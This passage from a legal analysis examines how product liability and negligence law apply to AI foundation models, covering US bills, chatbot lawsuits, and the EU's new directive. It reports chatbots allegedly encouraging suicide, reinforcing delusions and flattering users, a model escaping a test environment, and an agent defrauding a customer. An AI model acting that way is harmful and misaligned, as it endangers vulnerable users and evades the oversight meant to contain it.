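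She must then prove that the defect caused her injury. If the defect is the lack of a drug database, this is fairly simple, because the database would have supplied the right figure. If it is the lack of an adequate warning, someone has to guess what she would have done after reading one. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often presume that plaintiffs would have followed such a warning.

The subscriber also needs evidence of what happened. Escola's bottle had been thrown away by the time of the trial, and a developer may have retired the version of the model that gave the wrong answer. The Future of Life Institute bill would make developers keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would let courts infer a defect from the accident itself, much as the majority did in *Escola*,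 if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects and this one was not caused solely by something else.

### When the supplier of a part has to pay

Escola sued the bottler rather than the company that made the glass. Traynor thought a manufacturer should be liable for a flaw in another company's component even if no inspection could have revealed it. By that reasoning, the health-app firm would be liable for a wrong figure that came from the model. Whether the developer is also liable depends largely on the component-parts rule.

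The component parts rule protects a company that supplies a sound part for someone else's defective product. Without it, a screw manufacturer would have to study every machine that anyone might build with its screws. Under Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, the part must not be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and the manufacturer of the finished product must have changed or transformed it. The California Courts of Appeal (2015) gave two exceptions in a suit against the supplier Calsol. A supplier is liable if a defect in the part itself causes the injury, or if the supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the product and this integration makes the product defective. Otherwise the rule blocks both negligence and strict liability claims.

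If the app firm fine-tuned the model on a faulty dosage table, the rule would protect the developer, and only the firm would be liable. If the wrong figure came from the developer's training and the model was defective by the tests above, both companies would be liable.

The careless system prompt is the hard case. The developer would say that it sold a general tool, not a medical adviser, and that a bolt made for bookcases does not become defective when somebody uses it in an aircraft. This would be a good argument if the documentation told customers to check medical figures, but not if the developer had advertised the model for health apps. The developer would also have trouble meeting the requirement that the app firm changed or transformed the part, because a system prompt leaves the weights unchanged. If the app does little more than pass questions to the model and display the answers,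 a court could reasonably conclude that the subscriber was using the developer's product directly.

A developer could also lose its protection by helping too much with the integration. If its engineers wrote and tested the prompt with the app firm, the developer would probably have taken a substantial part. It is less clear whether hosting the model and monitoring its use would count. If they did, the rule would give developers an unfortunate reason to avoid helping their customers with safety.

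Sharkey thinks the law can already make developers responsible for some dangers that customers add. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had sold equipment, such as pumps and turbines, and others later added parts containing asbestos. The US Supreme Court held that the equipment makers could have a duty to warn about the asbestos, since they were often better placed to do so than the makers of the parts. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might also have to warn or add safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning the model on child sexual abuse material. The case supports this suggestion only loosely, because the Court limited the duty to equipment that needed the dangerous part in order to work, and no image generator needs to be trained on such material.

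*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) also starts from the law on components, but would have courts weigh factors such as each company's expertise, its part in causing the harm, whether it should have foreseen the particular use, and the stage at which a safety measure would have been most efficient. This approach suits the careless prompt, where both companies could have prevented the error, but it would make it harder for companies to know in advance who is liable.

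### Two bills compared

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, quotes Durbin as saying that the bill would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Two more senators joined in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, which lists no votes on the bill. The act would create a federal right to sue and let states pass stronger protections, whereas the Future of Life Institute wrote its bill for states to add to their existing law.

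| | Future of Life Institute bill | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | General-purpose models that could cause death or other serious harm without human control | Almost any AI system, however simple |
| Defects | Existing state tests, plus factors such as human control, security and testing | Careless design or warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous defects regardless of care |
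| Changes by others | The developer must prove an unforeseeable alteration that caused the harm | No strict liability for harm caused solely by a change the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate |
| Obeying safety rules | Not a complete defence | Not a complete defence, but breaking the rules makes the product defective |
| App firms | Liable alongside the developer if they contributed to the harm | Mostly liable only for major changes or deliberate misuse, or when the developer cannot pay or be sued |
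| Contracts | No limits on users' claims, and no agreements that make others cover the developer's liability | No waivers of rights or unreasonable limits on liability |

The Future of Life Institute's bill covers more companies than its promoters say. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the institute's summary for legislators, says that the bill covers only models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and that startups would not be liable. But the bill's definition of a frontier model has no computing threshold. A company counts as a frontier developer if it passes that threshold or if it "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. A startup with a small companion chatbot could qualify if the chatbot was able to cause severe psychological harm. App firms that only deploy a frontier model would also be liable, as the summary states further down.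 If legislators want to regulate only the largest developers, they would need to rewrite the definitions.

The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, is too broad on its face. Its definition of an AI system includes any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to help with decisions, which seems to cover spreadsheets. It also lets people sue over financial loss, damaged reputations and emotional distress, which ordinary products liability rarely compensates.

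The Act is unclear about what plaintiffs must prove. To prove careless design, they would need to identify a reasonable alternative unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A separate clause makes developers strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if they took all possible care, but gives no test for identifying one. A plaintiff without an alternative design would presumably sue under the strict liability clause, and courts would have to decide whether Congress intended to allow that. The Act defines "design" to include the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and unexpected behaviour, which answers part of Ramakrishnan's objection to the word.

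If the wrong dose came from the model's training, the subscriber could sue the developer under either bill. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that had not made major changes could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was in court and able to pay. But the app is an AI system under the Act, so the firm that built it is probably a developer too and could not rely on this rule.

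If the firm's faulty dosage table caused the error, the AI LEAD Act should protect the model's developer, because the model was sound when it was sold. The Future of Life Institute's bill gives the developer less protection. It treats routine fine-tuning as foreseeable, so the developer would remain the manufacturer, and it treats a harmful output as the product of the model. The developer could still argue that the model was not defective, perhaps by relying on the component-parts rule, which the bill does not mention. If that argument failed, the developer and the firm would be jointly and severally liable, so the subscriber could collect the whole sum from either one and leave the two to divide it.

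A developer's standard terms might require the app firm to reimburse it for any lawsuit about the app, so a developer that lost in court could still pass the cost to a company with far less expertise. The Future of Life Institute's bill would cancel such terms. The AI LEAD Act would bar terms that unreasonably limit liability, which may or may not cover a promise to reimburse the developer. Neither bill would prevent a developer from charging higher prices to cover the risk, which Traynor would have approved of.

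### Whether a wrong answer is protected speech

The app's figure did harm only because the subscriber read it and believed it, unlike a bottle, which injures people physically. American courts have been reluctant to apply products liability to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher. The court treated the printed book as a product but not the ideas in it, and worried that liability would inhibit free expression.

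The same court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them directly as technical tools. Sharkey considers this distinction hair-splitting and points out that an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom. Even under that distinction, the subscriber has a decent argument that a maximum dose is more like a reading on a chart than a discussion of medicine, because it is a technical fact that people act on directly. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the app wrote its answer for her, while every pilot received the same charts.

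She has a stronger claim about the missing database check than about the sentence she read. A check for accuracy does not favour any opinion, and a company that sells a health adviser can hardly say that it meant to express a wrong dose. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that gives harmful advice about politics or religion, because almost any "safer design" would change the views it presents. The AI LEAD Act's findings assert that the bill does not implicate expressive speech, but a congressional finding cannot settle that constitutional question.

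Technology companies seem to take design claims seriously. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, said she was worried about products liability but not about defamation claims. Sharkey considers this the most telling moment of the hearing.

### Models that nobody sold

A products claim requires a commercial sale or release, which leaves some victims without one. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that uses an unreleased model as an online sales agent. The model encourages a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks him. The brother could sue the developer for negligence but not under products liability, because the developer never supplied the model to anyone. The same would be true if a developer lent a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, and an employee there stole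 it.

People could use negligence law for these cases and products liability for the rest. Ramakrishnan agrees that the gaps are a reason not to rely on products liability alone, but not a reason to reject it. He is more worried about attempts to close the gaps by stretching the definition of a sale. Everyone in the commercial chain can be liable for a defective product, so if giving away weights counted as distribution, a hobbyist who put the free model into a free app could be liable along with the company that trained it.

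The Future of Life Institute bill comes close to doing this. It treats a developer that releases weights as a manufacturer and does not excuse it for changes it should have known the release would allow, such as training away the safeguards. The bill's definition of a deployer includes anyone who makes a frontier model available to others, with no exception for hobbyists. A hobbyist would still have to be a proximate cause of the harm, but someone whose app gave the harmful answer would probably meet that test.

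The bill may also cover internal use and theft, because a deployer can be a company using a model for itself and courts must consider how well the developer protected the model's weights. But the bill relies on existing state law to decide what is defective, and a developer would argue that the usual requirement of a sale therefore applies too. The AI LEAD Act mostly leaves internal use and theft uncovered, because its test for defects applies at the time of sale or distribution.

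### Judging the product or the company

Sharkey thinks it is an advantage that a products claim focuses on the model instead of its developer's often opaque practices. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious weakness. Suppose a developer's software flags suspicious requests for its employees to review, and the employees are too few or too careless to stop an attack. The model may have worked exactly as it should, and a jury that has to ask about alternative designs would be examining the model instead of the inadequate review.

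If a second model does the reviewing and misses an attack, the developer's liability for a defective product may depend on whether the reviewing model counts as a component of something the developer sold. That could depend on details unrelated to how careful the company was, such as whether the two models exchange information.

Bryan Choi, another law professor, makes a similar criticism, and Sharkey replies that a products claim does not stop anyone from looking at what people did. Plaintiffs can cite the developer's choices about data cleaning or testing as evidence that the design was defective. Ramakrishnan grants this but thinks the jury will still give those choices the wrong weight. A plaintiff can usually add a negligence claim, but that does not always help. In a case about the Chevrolet Blazer, a California court held that jurors could not find that the car's design was not defective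 and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently.

Ramakrishnan seems right about monitoring and testing, and Sharkey about cases like the wrong dose, where the complaint is only that a feature was missing. The Future of Life Institute tries to satisfy both with a bill that would make courts consider the developer's testing, security and monitoring when deciding whether a model is defective. This meets much of Ramakrishnan's objection, but it removes part of the products claim's appeal, because the subscriber would again be arguing about how the company behaved, although with better access to its records.

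Ramakrishnan also objects that products liability developed to protect customers and can neglect everyone else. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the company whose fertiliser they said had gone into the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because they had not shown that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. If courts reasoned the same way about AI, the victims of a cyberattack would lose because the model did what the attacker expected. A test that weighs a product's risks against its benefits avoids most of this problem, as long as the jury counts risks to people other than the customer. American legislators who prefer a test based on expectations could copy the European one, under which a product must be as safe as "a person is entitled to expect", whether or not that person bought it.

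## What courts and legislatures have decided so far

Judges have started to rule on whether software like foundation models is a product and whether its supplier can be liable, mostly in suits over chatbots and social media apps that young people used heavily. Many of these rulings are on motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow the claim. A plaintiff who wins at that stage can continue the case but has not yet proved anything. In some other rulings, judges decided only which court should hear a case.

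### A chatbot app as a product

The best-known American ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app's chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his friends and family, and felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with it. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google for negligence, products liability and deceptive trade practices, among other claims.

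The defendants argued that the app was a service rather than a product. Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the claims continue in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). Florida follows the American Law Institute's 1965 rule, which gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the word. Conway therefore looked at how other courts had treated software, and found that they generally refuse to call ideas and words products. But a Florida trial court had allowed someone hit by a Lyft driver to sue over Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted the driver, because that claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed.

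Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. Part of it concerned content, such as sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. The rest alleged design defects, namely that the app did not check users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that what the characters said may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

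The distinction works well for a missing age check, which a company can add without changing its chatbot's replies. It is harder to apply to the human mannerisms, because a chatbot's stutter is part of the text it writes, and Conway did not discuss this difficulty. Her reasoning about causes also favors plaintiffs, because almost any harmful answer can be traced to a missing feature that would have stopped it. The subscriber who took the wrong dose could use the same reasoning to sue over the missing database check.

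Garcia's negligence claim survived on a separate ground. Florida does not normally hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person, as a hospital has of a patient, and Conway found no authority for treating control over a chatbot as custody. However, Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. Conway held that, on the facts alleged, the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. This duty exists whether or not the app is a product, so it could also help the plaintiffs in the Florida State University suits.

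### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer. But she was not convinced that the chatbots' output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is a foundation model that writes text). She relied on Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* about platforms that leave their moderation to an AI model.

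Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", so the company could have raised the argument again later in the case. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing Garcia, overstates the ruling by presenting it as a finding that the output is not protected speech.

### Google as a supplier

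The part of the ruling about Google is the most relevant to developers that sell their models to other businesses. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model that Google declined to release publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to found Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing. In August 2024, Google licensed Character Technologies' model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men.

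Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of the app. Conway applied Florida's component-parts rule, which, like California's, makes exceptions for defective parts and for suppliers that substantially participate in integrating the part into the product. She wrote that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Conway thought these alleged contributions amounted to substantial participation. She contrasted them with a case in which a company's designing car seats together with the carmaker was not enough by itself.

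Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies to distribute a defective product. The plaintiff alleged that Google's researchers had identified dangers in LaMDA and that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. The platforms in *Taamneh*, by contrast, had treated Islamic State like any other user.

In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman called the ruling on components historic. Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

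The ruling has limited value as a precedent because few developers see a model's inventors leave to build something similar, rent them the computers to run it and then hire them back. In one respect, though, an ordinary developer is easier to sue than Google was. A company that sells access through an API plainly supplies the model, whereas Garcia still had to prove that Google had supplied any part of the app. Conway also gave a lot of weight to computing services, which suggests that hosting a model might count as taking part in its integration. If other judges agree, a developer could lose the protection of the component-parts rule even when the app firm's careless prompt caused the wrong dose.

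Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle the case before a jury heard it, as a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reports that the agreements covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the two sides 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's ruling therefore never reached an appeals court. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

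### Social media companies and negligence

California judge Carolyn Kuhl had already reached the opposite conclusion about social media in October 2023. She held that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were not products, which ended the strict liability claims in a large group of suits she oversees in Los Angeles. The plaintiffs are young people who blame the platforms for addiction, depression, eating disorders and other harms.

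But Kuhl let the plaintiffs sue for negligence over many of the same features, including endless feeds, intrusive notifications, and weak age checks and parental controls. She found that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred a negligence claim based on a platform's design rather than on what other users had posted. A month later, a federal judge hearing a parallel group of cases in California decided that some features of these platforms were enough like physical goods to support a product liability claim. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* urges California's state courts to accept that view, which they have not yet done.

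The first trial in Kuhl's cases showed that a plaintiff can win millions of dollars without a products claim. Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said that the design of YouTube and Instagram had addicted her to them at a young age. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The jurors had to decide, among other things, whether a reasonable platform designer or operator would have warned of the danger. Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with her on every question and that the jury put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube.

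On 9 June, Kuhl denied the companies a new trial and again rejected their Section 230 argument, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The next test case ended when a minor from Florida dropped the claims against Meta. The lawyers and scholars in Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* thought the two results were a poor guide to how thousands of similar cases would end. Appeals courts still have to resolve important legal questions.

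State governments have used consumer protection law, which also does not require a products claim. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial brought by four other states, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states and territories for up to $17.1 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that $12 billion is guaranteed, while most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable obligations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still sue.

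Meta also agreed to change its platforms. ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. The company must also check users' ages, restrict teenagers' access at night and give an independent auditor access to its staff and data. A settlement creates no precedent, but this one may help future users more than the Los Angeles verdict, which made the companies pay but did not require them to redesign anything.

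Kuhl's ruling that platforms are not products offers chatbot companies little reassurance. To avoid Section 230, the social media plaintiffs had to separate each design feature from other people's posts. A plaintiff suing over text that a model itself generated mostly does not have to do this.

### The suits against OpenAI

The largest group of private AI suits is in San Francisco. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT, particularly when it ran on the GPT-4o model, harmed them or their relatives by reinforcing delusions or encouraging suicide. They blame features such as a memory that stored intimate details, imitation of human empathy, and a tendency to flatter and agree with users.

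In the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (February 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve of these cases so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping, while two of the plaintiffs opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until the new judge took over. The group is officially named "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but his order does not address whether ChatGPT is a product.

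The San Francisco judge can consider both Kuhl's and Conway's reasoning. If the judge follows Kuhl's, the plaintiffs could lose their strict liability claims but continue with negligence. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product in its motions in the Florida State University suits, so a federal judge in Florida could decide the question first.

A federal court has so far issued only a procedural ruling in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking with ChatGPT, which allegedly reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. His estate sued over his suicide, and a separate case in the California state courts concerns his mother's killing. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the state case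 raised similar issues.

Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He also made a point that could matter at trial: a claim for failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known more about the risk of suicide than about the risk of violence towards others, or the reverse.

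State governments have also begun to sue. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI assured people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

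A charge of false assurance suits a case like the wrong dose fairly well. A state would have to show only that the company had promised more safety than it delivered, not that the model had a safer alternative design. The weakness is that a company can avoid such claims by promising less, without making its model any safer.

Iowa has added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. Product liability claims rarely cover models that have not been sold, so Iowa's suit could show whether state law covers harm from internal testing. The four private suits that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed on the same day will probably join the San Francisco group of cases.

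### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the company supplies it over the internet. Its preamble lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their developers as manufacturers. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

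Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they did not use for work, but not for purely financial loss or damage to reputation. The subscriber's injury would qualify, but if the app firm lost customers because of the wrong dose, it would have to sue the developer on other grounds.

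She could probably sue both companies. The maker of a defective component is liable if another manufacturer built it into a product and the component made that product defective. Components can be intangible and include digital services that a product needs to work, so a model that an app reaches through an API should count. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design, which would protect it against the app firm's faulty dosage table. If the model was defective, the two companies would be jointly and severally liable, as under the Future of Life Institute's bill. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified version, which could apply to extensive fine-tuning.

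The directive also eases the problem of proof that troubled Traynor in *Escola*. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, but the court must presume a defect if

- the company does not disclose the evidence
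- the product broke mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use

A further presumption, which could matter more for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and a developer that hosts its model would be well placed to do so because it has the logs and can rerun the question.

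Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that appeared only after they put a product on the market. The directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that keeps control of a hosted model would remain responsible for such defects after launch. Manufacturers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence.

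The subscriber's biggest difficulty in Europe might be the familiar rule, stated in the preamble, that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian paper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. An app firm might compare its wrong figure to the newspaper's. The comparison seems weak to the extent that the subscriber paid for software to work out an answer for her, since a medical calculator that gives the wrong result is malfunctioning. But the directive does not clearly distinguish wrong information from malfunctioning software, so courts will have to.

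The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a model's weights online would not be liable, but a business that builds the model into a paid app would be liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the app. Supplying software in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial activity, and a court might also treat giving away weights to promote paid services as commercial.

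The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company on the directive alone. Judges would have to interpret the state's existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, but the wording of a 1980s statute about movable goods may not cover a chatbot. The same wrong dose could therefore lead to different results in neighbouring countries for a time.

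### Sharing blame between companies, and blaming the AI

Colorado has legislated on how developers and deployers divide responsibility, but only for discrimination. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's 2026 replacement for its earlier AI Act. When someone sues under state anti-discrimination law over an important decision that an automated system materially influenced, the court allocates fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed.

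Dividing fault this way is fairer to a developer that played a small part in the harm than making it jointly liable for all of the harm, as the European directive does. It can be worse for the victim if the deployer was mostly at fault and has gone bankrupt. The Colorado rule would not apply to the wrong dose, because that involves no discrimination.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the injury, argue that they could not have foreseen it, or point to another person's fault. In the wrong-dose case, the developer and the app firm could therefore blame each other, but neither could argue that the model caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new claim or make either company strictly liable.

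Jurors may blame the AI even if no lawyer suggests it. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans short accounts of accidents involving generative AI, such as a bad weight-loss plan and a loss of data, and asked them to divide the fault. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide it again. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed the system.

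AB 316 does not prevent this shift, which could reduce what a victim recovers. The researchers suggest making careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable. Participants in the experiment read brief summaries online and did not deliberate as a jury would, so the size of the effect in a real trial is uncertain. The experiment also treated the deployer as the only company involved, and the researchers expected developers and deployers to divide liability between themselves by contract. A small app firm that has to accept a developer's standard terms may have little say in that division.

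A Chinese court has reportedly ruled for the company in a case about a chatbot's wrong answer. A user named Liang asked the chatbot about a university, and it gave false information about one of the campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan. According to Chinese press reports, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the offer did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not authorised it to make promises.

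The court also reportedly treated the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault. It found no fault, because the company had warned users that answers might be wrong and had used accepted techniques to make them more accurate. It also found no proof that the false answer had caused Liang any loss. The judges worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. They had little reason to consider physical injury, and it would be much harder to argue that a general warning is enough if a chatbot gave someone a wrong drug dose. Liang would probably have lost under the European directive too, even though it treats software as a product, because a false answer about a campus caused none of the kinds of harm it covers.

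## The case for a duty of reasonable care backed by regulation

Judge Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims before the first social media trial in Los Angeles, but the plaintiff won on negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should be the main rule for foundation models too, even in states that decide models are products. He also wants judges to fill two gaps in negligence law, and legislators to regulate developers before anyone gets hurt.

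### Why negligence suits a general-purpose model

Negligence law covers almost any conduct, including that of a developer that secures its model weights poorly or loses control of a model it never sold. Products liability mostly does not cover those cases. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. A court could find the company's containment careless without deciding whether it had sold anything. In 2026, an OpenAI model did escape from a test environment.

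Negligence also lets a court consider a model's benefits to people who do not pay its developer. Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Most students would use the same skills honestly, but if the developer had to pay for every theft by someone the model had taught, it might stop offering programming lessons. Under negligence, the developer would have to pay only if it had been careless to release the model in that form.

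A jury can get this wrong, and a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins. But judges already have ways to end weak negligence cases early. They can rule that a whole category of defendants owes no duty, as they did for car dealers who don't check driving licences, or that no reasonable jury could find the conduct careless. Ramakrishnan insists that developers should have some liability for misuse but does not say how much, so two judges who both accepted his approach could reach opposite results in the Florida State University suits.

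### Financial and emotional harm

Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that cheats a customer out of her savings. She probably cannot recover from the developer in negligence, because American courts rarely recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender that had relied on a careless audit could not sue the accountants for negligence because it had no special relationship with them. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot draws him into sexual conversations would usually lose as well. Ramakrishnan calls these cases "remedial black holes". The company that OpenAI's escaped model hacked may also have no remedy, because a victim that loses no data and only spends money investigating an intrusion generally has no tort claim.

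A general duty to avoid financial or emotional harm would go too far. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, some users described feelings close to bereavement, and few people would want them all to be able to sue. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a narrower duty to take care not to release a model that acts in ways that would be crimes or intentional torts (deliberate civil wrongs such as fraud or false imprisonment) if a human did the same. The cheated customer and the child could then sue a careless developer, but the users who missed GPT-4o could not.

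He thinks judges could adopt this duty without a statute. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and those promises may be part of why governments held back from regulating. In 2023, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank that allegedly should have known one of its employees was likely to commit fraud, even though the victim's loss was purely financial. A developer is more directly connected to the wrong than that bank was, because it made the agent, while the bank only hired the employee.

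The proposal is persuasive for fraud, where everybody agrees on what the wrong is. It fits less well when a customer-service model mistakenly offers someone a bargain, because a human who made that offer would not normally have committed a tort. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might borrow from contract law in such cases. Each rule they borrowed would help some victims but make it harder for developers to know in advance what they have to guard against.

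### Whether a model can intend anything

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and it is doubtful whether a model has intentions. If liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by using software to do what its employees are not allowed to do. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts apply objective standards, which do not require proof of a state of mind. They regard the people and companies behind an AI program as responsible and favour a negligence-based approach because it can adapt to new problems.

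In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose sometimes treating a model's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the model a legal person. They rely on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. The cheated customer would probably not need to choose between these views, because Ramakrishnan's duty requires only comparing what the model did with what a human fraudster does, and the developer is liable for its own carelessness.

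### Proving that a developer was careless

A plaintiff also has to show what the developer did wrong, which can be expensive even when the model's behaviour was plainly unacceptable. She needs an expert on frontier models, and many of them work or used to work for the developers, or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan would let her reach a jury by proving that a malfunction in the model caused her injury. The jury could then infer carelessness, much as the jury in *Escola* did from a burst bottle. A stronger version of the rule would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

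He suggests that a court could define a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. A chatbot that urges a suicidal user to kill himself has malfunctioned under either definition. One that gives a doctor a plausible but wrong diagnosis probably has not, so a patient harmed by it would have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way.

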